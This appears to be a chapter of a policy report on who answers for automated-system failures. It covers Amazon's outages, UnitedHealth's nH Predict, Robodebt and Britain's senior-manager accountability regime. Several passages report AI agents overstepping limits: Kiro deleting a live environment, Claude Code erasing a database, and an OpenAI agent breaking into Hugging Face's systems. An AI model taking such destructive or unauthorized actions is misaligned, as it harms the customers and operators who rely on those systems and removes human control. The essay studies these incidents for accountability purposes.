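The retailer's refund agent is invented, and nobody in the experiments had to face angry customers or reporters. Several real organizations have faced them after an automated system failed. One can compare their cases by asking who could have stopped the system, what the organization said, who bore the consequences, and who held override authority afterward.

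Only some of these systems were AI agents, and one did little more than simple arithmetic, but they all raise the same questions about authority and blame. We know about these failures from leaks, lawsuits and inquiries. A company that let its night-shift reviewer pause the system would not have made the news, so the cases can show that a predicted behavior occurs but not how common it is. People also rarely admit to avoiding blame, so we have to infer their motives.

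### Amazon's agent and the deleted environment

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, uses and sells a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December, after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. The agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software runs. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee also told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

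Amazon blamed a 13-hour AWS outage, reportedly caused by its own AI tools, on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls." An engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the involvement of AI a "coincidence," according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

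These accounts can be reconciled, because the permissions made it possible to delete the environment and the agent, if the newspaper's sources are right, chose to do it. Amazon's statement does not address what Kiro did. Its comparison with other tools is fair with regard to permissions, but an engineer with too much access might work for years without deleting a live system. One would need to know how often agents and people with the same access do something destructive before calling the agent's involvement a coincidence.

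The engineer probably had a chance to stop the agent. AWS told The Stack, a technology publication, that Kiro by default requests authorization before acting. An AWS spokesperson, quoted in an article reposted on longform.social, said the mistake was that the engineer "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had," not the approval itself. Kiro, like most agents, worked with the same privileges as its user. If so, the engineer had the right to refuse and a working way to do it, but underestimated the damage an approval could do.

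AWS would not give details of the exchange between the engineer and the agent. Those details matter because approving a request to delete a live environment is much more careless than approving a vague request to repair one. The label "user error" may also cover mistakes by two people, since whoever gave the role too many permissions may not have been the engineer who used it.

Customers in the affected region, in mainland China, lost the use of a billing tool for some hours. The unnamed engineer took the public blame. Afterward, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems, which gave an engineer's colleague the authority to refuse access and so stop a mistake. This change followed from Amazon's diagnosis, since it put a new check on the engineer. Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards, and some that it did not describe may have restricted Kiro.

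The two sides also disagree about whether a second incident affected AWS. Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* that AI tools had been involved in another recent disruption. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links that disruption to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false," but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

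### Amazon's retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*'s account of internal documents, describes two of them. On March 2, Amazon's assistant Q helped cause wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, an outage led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone deployed a change without the formal process for documenting and approving it.

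On March 10, retail technology leaders discussed the outages. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that CNBC also reported the deletion.

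Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial claims, and that the meeting was a routine weekly one.

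Amazon has a good point about scale. A missing approval did far more damage than the AI tool, which played a part in about 2 percent of the orders lost on those two days, if Amazon meant the March 2 incident.

Amazon's own account includes bad advice from an AI tool, which makes it harder to accept that the cause was unrelated to AI. An engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki directly, but might also have noticed how old the page was. Amazon's answer and the document could both be right, because the answer was about outages in a single week, while the deleted reference was about a trend over several months.

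The deletion looks like a presentational strategy, but we don't know who removed the sentence or why. An editor who knew that AI had played a part in only one of that week's outages might have thought the sentence was misleading. The deletion would matter more if the people at the meeting then failed to discuss how engineers were using AI. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, did acknowledge in a note to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established.

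The remaining dispute is over whether Amazon introduced a new approval requirement. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which is based on the *Financial Times* report, describes a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

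Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes internal documents that set out temporary rules for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV reports that engineers working on these systems had to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal tool, and pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction."

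Amazon's denial could be literally true if these rules applied to all changes, whether or not an engineer had used AI. An engineer who used AI on one of the 335 systems would still have needed new approvals. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate to suggest that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. This does not rule out such a requirement for some AI-assisted changes.

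Who has override authority depends on which report, if either, is right. Under the rule that the *Financial Times* described, senior engineers could block AI-assisted work and would presumably answer for what they let through. Under the temporary rules, any two reviewers could block a change to an important system, regardless of how the engineer had written it. If neither report is right, the engineers have updated guidance and about the same authority as before.

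Adding reviewers helps only if they check the code. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether." This is one anonymous person's impression, but it is a reason to ask how many changes reviewers have rejected.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how Amazon's practice has developed since. In it, Somarouthu, a developer, describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent can read the team's AWS accounts but cannot change them. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, with links to the evidence for each claim. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do.

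This arrangement would have prevented the December outage as the *Financial Times* described it, because an agent with read-only access can't delete anything. But an engineer who has just woken up and sees a finished diagnosis is likely to show automation bias, a weakness the post doesn't dwell on. The post describes only one team and appears on the website of a product that Amazon sells.

In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. Engineers judged by results have less reason to give an agent work just to be seen using it. The change may make them more willing to stop an agent, but it gives them no new authority to do so.

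### UnitedHealth and the program that was only a guide

Patients and their families sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it had used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for care that physicians had approved. The program, developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, predicts what care patients will need after they leave the hospital. According to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), the lawsuit alleges that the company knew the program was wrong 90 percent of the time and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth argues that the program did not make the coverage decisions.

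UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, says the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

UnitedHealth has a strong legal reason to say that people made the decisions. Its plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' legal claims but let the contract claims proceed, because they depend on whether the company kept to that statement. If UnitedHealth blamed the program, it would concede much of the plaintiffs' case. Its account may still be true, since a company whose physicians had decided every claim would give the same answer.

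If that account is right, the medical staff could have overridden the program whenever they disagreed with it. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected length. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, employees could have given one patient extra days by shortening someone else's stay. Either way, the goal would have given employees a good reason not to depart from the projection, even if they had the authority to do so.

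If the allegations are true, the patients bore the consequences. The magistrate judge's *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not by itself show that the denials were wrong or that the program caused them.

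The order, dated March 9, 2026, is also unusual because it gives outsiders a way to find out who controlled the system. The company must identify the people who developed, approved and implemented nH Predict, and the members of its internal AI Review Board. It must also hand over documents about the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommended care, which could show whether employees were penalized for departing from the projections. The judge did not require the company to hand over the source code.

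UnitedHealth had objected that naming everyone involved in the decisions to end coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees. This is the problem of many hands on a very large scale. With so many people involved, it is hard to believe that any one employee could have answered for the results, though a small review board might have.

The case is far from a verdict. UnitedHealth received an extension until April 29 to produce the documents, InsuranceNewsNet reported. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert declarations on whether the case should proceed as a class action. By August 17, when the plaintiffs filed their *Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits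 over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court had not decided what part nH Predict played in the denials.

None of these orders changes who may override the program. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the subsidiary was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. The new name may have helped to deflect criticism, as with the Minerals Management Service, but companies rename subsidiaries for many reasons.

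### Stanford's vaccine list

Stanford Medical Center blamed the algorithm it used in December 2020 to decide which staff would get the first COVID-19 vaccines. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* recounts that only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, although many worked on the front lines. Some administrators and people working remotely were selected. At least 100 residents protested. The hospital's leaders apologized and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms."

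The algorithm was fairly simple. Eileen Guo and Karen Hao obtained a description of it for *MIT Technology Review* at the time and found a formula that awarded points for factors such as age and job risk. People had chosen the factors and their weights. The formula produced a list, which the leaders could have read and corrected before anyone received an injection. They had the authority to override it and more time to do so than most supervisors of an AI agent have.

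The immediate harm fell on Stanford's residents, who had to keep treating patients without a vaccine. The excuse does not seem to have satisfied them. Some chanted "Algorithm sucks" and held signs reading "We don't trust them," apparently blaming the leaders too. The leaders promised to revise the plan and so kept control of the list, but they now knew the residents would check it.

Killoran and Park treat anger at an algorithm as useful information about where an organization has failed. For example, complaints that nobody understands a system point to a lack of transparency, and complaints that nobody could change its decision suggest that it has taken too much authority from people. This is a sensible way to read the Stanford protest, but it works less well when the organization controls what the public knows, because customers can't complain about a program they have never heard of.

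An organization may also be able to make its system easier to blame. In Joo's first study, 180 people read about real failures of AI systems and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind in the AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. The shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI left less for the others, and the study did not show whether people judged the AI's mind or its responsibility first. In later experiments, some participants read about a vaccine-allocation AI called Tay, which was described as liking coffee and having a dog. Joo concludes that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame it receives.

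### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. It spread the annual income in a person's tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then lived on benefits for six months, the scheme assigned them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, and calculated a debt from the difference.

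Compliance officers had previously investigated such mismatches, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. This is a severe example of what Hood calls individualization, because it left recipients with the risk of the government's mistakes.

In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the scheme illegal and called it "crude and cruel". Ministers and department heads could have stopped it, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Staff who dealt with the debts also objected. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns as far as the head of the department but had no power to halt the scheme.

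The government publicly defended the system and did not blame the computer. The commission found that the minister then responsible, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected the finding. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in late 2019, while it was losing a court case. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts.

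Robodebt differs from the other cases because a commission with the power to demand documents and testimony traced the decisions to senior people. The commission referred some of them, in a sealed chapter, for possible further action, but this came years after the damage, when many of those involved had changed jobs. It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body have the power to audit such systems. Such an auditor could question a scheme from outside the department that benefits from it.

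### The school in Minab

AI's role is least certain in the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war that began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) reported that Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams may have been working at once.

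Press reports that cite US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Each explanation makes different people responsible. Outdated intelligence is a failure by whoever maintained the target records, and a person with the authority to stop the strike may have ignored a warning. Over-reliance on AI could mean that the software was wrong, that people trusted it too much, or both.

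Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that he said a human makes the final decision. If so, someone had the authority to refuse the strike, but that person may not have had accurate information or enough time. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so it is too early to blame either the software or the officer, or to say whether anyone's authority has changed.

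### Who blames the machine

Organizations that sell AI were expected to blame users more often than organizations that only use it. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed a user. Palantir, which sells Maven, denied that its software was at fault, while officials on the buyer's side complained of over-reliance on AI. Stanford, which was not selling its formula, blamed the formula. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada tried to distance itself from its own chatbot.

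This pattern is expected, but only the Stanford case has a reasonably clear account of the cause. Amazon may have called the December outage a user error because it was one. UnitedHealth also protected its program from blame, but its contracts explain that at least as well as any wish to sell software. The more general prediction, that speakers choose the explanation that harms them least, fits all these cases, but it is also easier to satisfy, because anyone who knows what an organization said can usually think of a way it helped the organization.

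One small case goes against the prediction. Nolan describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a live website's database while an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using it. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had incorrect information about what was safe to delete. Grigorev was a customer and could have blamed the vendor, but he wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He had chosen the settings and run the agent himself, so he had no subordinate to blame, and he recovered the data. A manager with a large staff and millions of lost orders has more to gain from blaming someone or something else.

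In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) compares the developer of such an agent to the owner of a dog that bites someone. This comparison is an outside commentator's judgment and is not evidence that OpenAI or Hugging Face accepted responsibility.

### Where the authority went

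The predictions about agency strategies were that answerability would move down the organization or outside it while control stayed near the top. UnitedHealth comes closest to this pattern, if STAT's report is accurate. Its clinical employees officially made the decisions, but their managers set a goal that discouraged them from disagreeing with the program. Amazon's public explanation focused on an engineer, but the company also gave that engineer's colleagues the power to refuse a change, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted someone to blame.

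Amazon's extra reviewers also fit the prediction that companies would require more people to sign off where failures attract more publicity, since the temporary rules covered the systems that shoppers use. But outages in those systems also cost the most, so a company that cared only about reliability would have chosen the same ones. The number of changes the reviewers sent back would be more informative.

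Amazon may already have better evidence than any of these public cases provides. It says it reviews its operational failures, whether or not customers noticed them, through a process called Correction of Error. A researcher with access to these reviews could compare failures that newspapers reported with similar ones that they did not. If engineers took the blame about equally often in both groups, publicity would not explain much. If reviewers more often criticized an agent's design or a manager's decision about permissions when the failure was unreported, it would be reasonable to suspect that the public explanations were partly tailored to the public.

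## Do rules that name individuals change behavior?

Banks and listed companies have had to name accountable people for years. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether requiring a named owner for each AI agent would make people more careful with agents, although the people they name are usually far more senior than an agent's owner would be.

### How Britain's regime works

In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that top British bankers had escaped responsibility for failures on their watch by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The UK responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and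 soundness of the larger firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct toward customers and markets.

Suppose the refund agent belonged to a bank and handled disputed card payments. The bank would already have a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, listing what that person answers for. The head of retail banking might answer for card services, and the chief operating officer for computer systems. A responsibilities map would show how the statements fit together, who reports to whom, and which committees make which decisions. Drawing the map should expose gaps and overlaps in responsibility.

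If the agent's refusals broke a rule, the regulator could use these documents to find the senior manager in charge of that activity. Under the duty of responsibility, it would then have to prove that the bank broke the rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had first passed a harsher version, which presumed that managers were at fault unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps, but replaced it in 2016 before it took effect.

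A manager who set sensible limits, checked that they worked and acted on warnings should escape a penalty even if the agent failed, because the duty is not strict liability. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business follows the regulations. The firm must also certify every year that employees below them who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

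### Evaluations and penalties

The official evidence is favorable but weak. The PRA surveyed 120 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and around 95 percent reported a positive effect on individual behavior. Lindsay Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the sample was less than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions. The firms were also answering their own regulator, and few would tell it that their managers had ignored its rules. Such a survey also cannot separate the regime's effect from that of everything else that made banks more careful after the financial crisis.

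The PRA sees the regime mainly as a supervisory tool and acknowledges that cases take a long time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020). A supervisor worried about an agent can call the manager responsible for it and ask what its limits are. That could improve behavior without a fine, and outsiders would probably not hear about it.

Fines under the regime have been rare. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* counted 34 FCA investigations since 2016 and one successful action. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. By April 27, 2022, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* predicted more fines within two years.

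More recent figures are harder to interpret because most cover everyone the FCA pursues. It fined 18 individuals in the 2025/26 financial year, up from 13, while fines on firms fell from 16 to 7, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*. The law firm Ashurst obtained a more useful breakdown through a freedom of information request. Of the 45 individuals the FCA began investigating between November 2024 and July 2025, seven were senior managers, three of them chief executives.

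FIN's *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026) reports that six of the 23 enforcement operations the FCA opened between June 3 and December 31, 2025, concerned only individuals. Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch* lists suspected fraud, false information, misappropriation and failures of personal oversight among the subjects of the FCA's investigations. Of these, only failures of personal oversight resemble the mistake an AI agent's owner is most likely to make. A small number of oversight cases could mean that senior managers are supervising well, or that failures are too hard to prove.

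HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed reducing the burden on firms without undermining the regime's overall effect. The FCA has since proposed that firms only notify it of some senior appointments that currently need its approval. Lawyers warned that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

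### TSB's chief information officer

The regulators did bring one detailed case about oversight, against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. Like the refund agent, TSB's new computer system came from a supplier that depended on other suppliers, though the case did not involve AI.

The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, expecting to save money by moving TSB off systems run by its former owner, Lloyds. TSB hired Sabadell's own technology subsidiaries (together, SABIS) to build and run the replacement. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for the work. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration, and he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as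 the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability.

On April 5, 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it expected to be ready. Some tests were unfinished. SABIS had heard from three of the four suppliers it considered critical, and the fourth replied five days later. Three of the four replies had caveats about outstanding work. Abarca did not ask for an updated confirmation. On April 17 he told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon." The board's papers included a 972-page memo recommending the move but not SABIS's letter.

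TSB switched systems that weekend, and going back was practically impossible. The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

The PRA and the FCA fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022. The following April, the PRA set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15 percent of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It faulted him for relying too heavily on SABIS's assurances and for not ensuring that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after services that moved early had problems.

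Abarca had enough power to avoid the failings the PRA fined him for. He could have asked SABIS for finished test results or shown the board the letter. He chaired the committee that oversaw the migration, and he had been instrumental in postponing it in 2017. He had also run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, so he presumably knew the supplier well.

He had much less power over the migration as a whole. The board had the final say on whether to proceed and delegated the approval to a subcommittee. Sabadell owned both the bank and its supplier, SABIS, so threatening to replace SABIS would have meant confronting the bank's parent company. The law firm Slaughter and May investigated and found that the board had not fully understood the new system and that SABIS had failed to test one of its two data centers (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*,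 2019). The firm also criticized senior staff at Sabadell (Finextra, *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem*).

TSB responded that the evidence its board saw had indicated readiness. That defense is reasonable up to a point, but it also directs attention to whoever supplied the evidence. The heads of TSB's business functions had all signed the same statement that their own areas were ready, but Abarca's had the extra paragraph about SABIS. The PRA criticized that paragraph in its case against him.

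Retail Banker International reported that the chief executive, Paul Pester, resigned in September 2018 and was due to receive £1.2 million for his notice period. That is almost 15 times Abarca's fine. Pay for a notice period is normal, but an ambitious executive comparing the two outcomes might still conclude that having a very precise statement of responsibilities is risky.

The reasonable-steps test roughly matched Abarca's liability to what he could control, because the PRA fined him only for omissions he could have corrected, not for everything that went wrong. But the case is discouraging for the idea that naming someone prevents failures, because Abarca had already been answerable under the regime for two years when he accepted SABIS's letter.

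### Chief executives who sign the accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to sign a certification for every quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the offense is willful.

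These penalties are far heavier than Abarca's, but prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, of charges over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. He was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act, and five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Abarca would probably have escaped punishment under a similar rule, because the PRA did not find that he knew his statement to the board was wrong.

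Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed the underlying business to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research spending. The act also reformed auditing and boards, so the signature requirement may not have caused these changes.

A regulator's order issued just before the act offers a better test of the signature alone. It required executives of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that share prices barely reacted, whether or not the executives signed on time, so investors apparently learned little from the signatures. The price reaction doesn't show whether executives checked the figures more carefully before signing.

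Many executives also ask their subordinates to sign sub-certifications, which are statements about their own departments. A finance director who has to sign one may bring up a problem that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The signed statement also gives the chief executive someone to blame later.

### The security chiefs of SolarWinds and Uber

In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its software updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. Timothy Brown, its head of security, had signed sub-certifications about its security controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Brown and the company in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's poor security. It did not sue the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

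A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, leaving mainly those about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Brown paid no penalty but spent two years as a defendant. Other security chiefs could learn from this that someone well below the top of a company can be sued over its failure, even if the case fails.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a crime. Hackers had stolen data from Uber in 2016, and Uber kept the theft quiet. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC was investigating Uber's security at the time, and Sullivan had recently given it sworn testimony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 he received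 three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding the breach, not for failing to prevent it, so the case should make named owners more willing to report failures. But Sullivan's own reputation depended on Uber's security, which gave him an unusually strong reason to keep the breach quiet. At sentencing, the judge asked why prosecutors had not charged Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive when Uber paid the hackers.

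### Risk, pay, recruitment and paperwork

The best evidence that personal liability changes risk-taking comes from a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021). States had by then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less family wealth at risk than those who married before it, and their banks borrowed more relative to capital, were more likely to break lending rules and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest for men with rich wives, so an unrelated difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain it.

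These bankers could lose a great deal of money. Abarca paid about a tenth of one year's income, and a typical agent owner might expect no fine, so a named-owner rule would probably have a much weaker effect unless the owner's career was also at stake.

Rules that name individuals may make them too cautious. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) found that American companies reduced investment and research spending after Sarbanes-Oxley, relative to British and Canadian companies. Some of the abandoned projects may have been bad, and the study doesn't show that certification alone caused the change. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that lighter liability had increased investment in the surrounding counties. An owner who refuses to launch an agent may be sensible or timid, depending on the agent, and the owner's employer may never find out which.

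Personal accountability also seems to affect pay and job security. Xue Wang (2010) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, finance chiefs at companies with weak internal controls earned less and lost their jobs more often, while those at companies with strong controls earned more. The act also made companies disclose those weaknesses, so boards may have been reacting to the disclosures rather than to the finance chief's signature. This suggests that publishing how often an owner's AI agents fail could matter as much as publishing the owner's name.

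DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the PRA's evaluation identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence of the British regime. A firm that has to defend an appointment to a regulator may well prefer someone who has already held a similar job. Few people have held a job overseeing AI agents, so firms might choose owners with compliance experience over those who understand the software.

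TSB had the 972-page memo, the matching statements and more than 40 reports on the migration from external consultants. A bank replacing all its core systems would need many documents anyway, so we can't tell how many were written to protect their authors. But the one letter that would have shown the board how tentative SABIS's assurances were stayed in a virtual data room.

### What British regulators say about AI

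The FCA holds that existing rules already cover AI. *FCA and PRA AI update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024) explains that the senior manager in charge of an area is responsible for the use of AI there. No senior manager role is specific to AI, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on whoever holds the chief operations function. At the bank with the refund agent, the head of retail banking and the chief operating officer could therefore each believe that the other was mainly responsible for the agent.

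In December 2025, FCA official Jessica Rusu said the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). In a report the next month, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators' approach gave firms "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI, as quoted in HFW's *AI in financial services*. More than 75 percent of British financial firms were already using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*.

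The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers before holding them accountable for harm caused by AI. Abarca's case depended on the same question, and he learned the PRA's answer five years after signing his statement. The FCA replied in April that it had engaged extensively with industry and that its 2024 update had set out how the framework applied, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

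The law firm Freshfields (2026) reported that the Mills Review, an FCA study of AI's longer-term effects published in July, found the framework sound but expected autonomous systems to put increasing pressure on the senior managers regime. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) discusses the problem of no longer having a human in the loop. A manager can ask an employee why they approved a payment, but if an agent approved it alone, the manager needs another way to show that the approvals were under control.

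On October 19 the FCA published its promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), with examples of good and poor practice. One of its three main subjects is governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expected a crackdown. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

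On November 24 the FCA said that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The regulator also warned that AI could blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. However, the senior managers regime applies only to firms the regulators authorize, so it usually won't cover executives at the company that supplies an agent.

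These rules establish who cannot be blameless by default, but not what a careful manager would do. The TSB case offers some guidance on purchased agents. A manager should probably ask the vendor for the results of completed tests, find out what the vendor knows about the company that supplies the underlying model, and repeat both checks after problems. A written promise that the next model update will be safe would not be enough.

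### From senior managers to agent owners

The British regime is good evidence for one version of a named-owner rule, in which an executive with a budget and a seat on the important committees answers for all the agents in one area. If 15 senior managers at a bank shared 600 agents equally, each would answer for 40. Taking reasonable steps would mean deciding which agents needed close supervision and making sure they got it, not reading every log. A regulator would then judge the manager's system of control, which is easier than judging thousands of separate decisions.

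It is much weaker evidence for putting a separate owner on every agent. Most of the 600 owners would be junior, and many, like the product manager, would be unable to pay for a weekend engineer. A reasonable-steps test would excuse them for lacking that power. That is fair to them, but it leaves nobody answerable for the missing engineer unless the rule also covers the executive who refused the money. The nearest British equivalent for less senior staff is annual certification by the employer, but the evaluations provide little evidence on whether certification alone makes people more careful.

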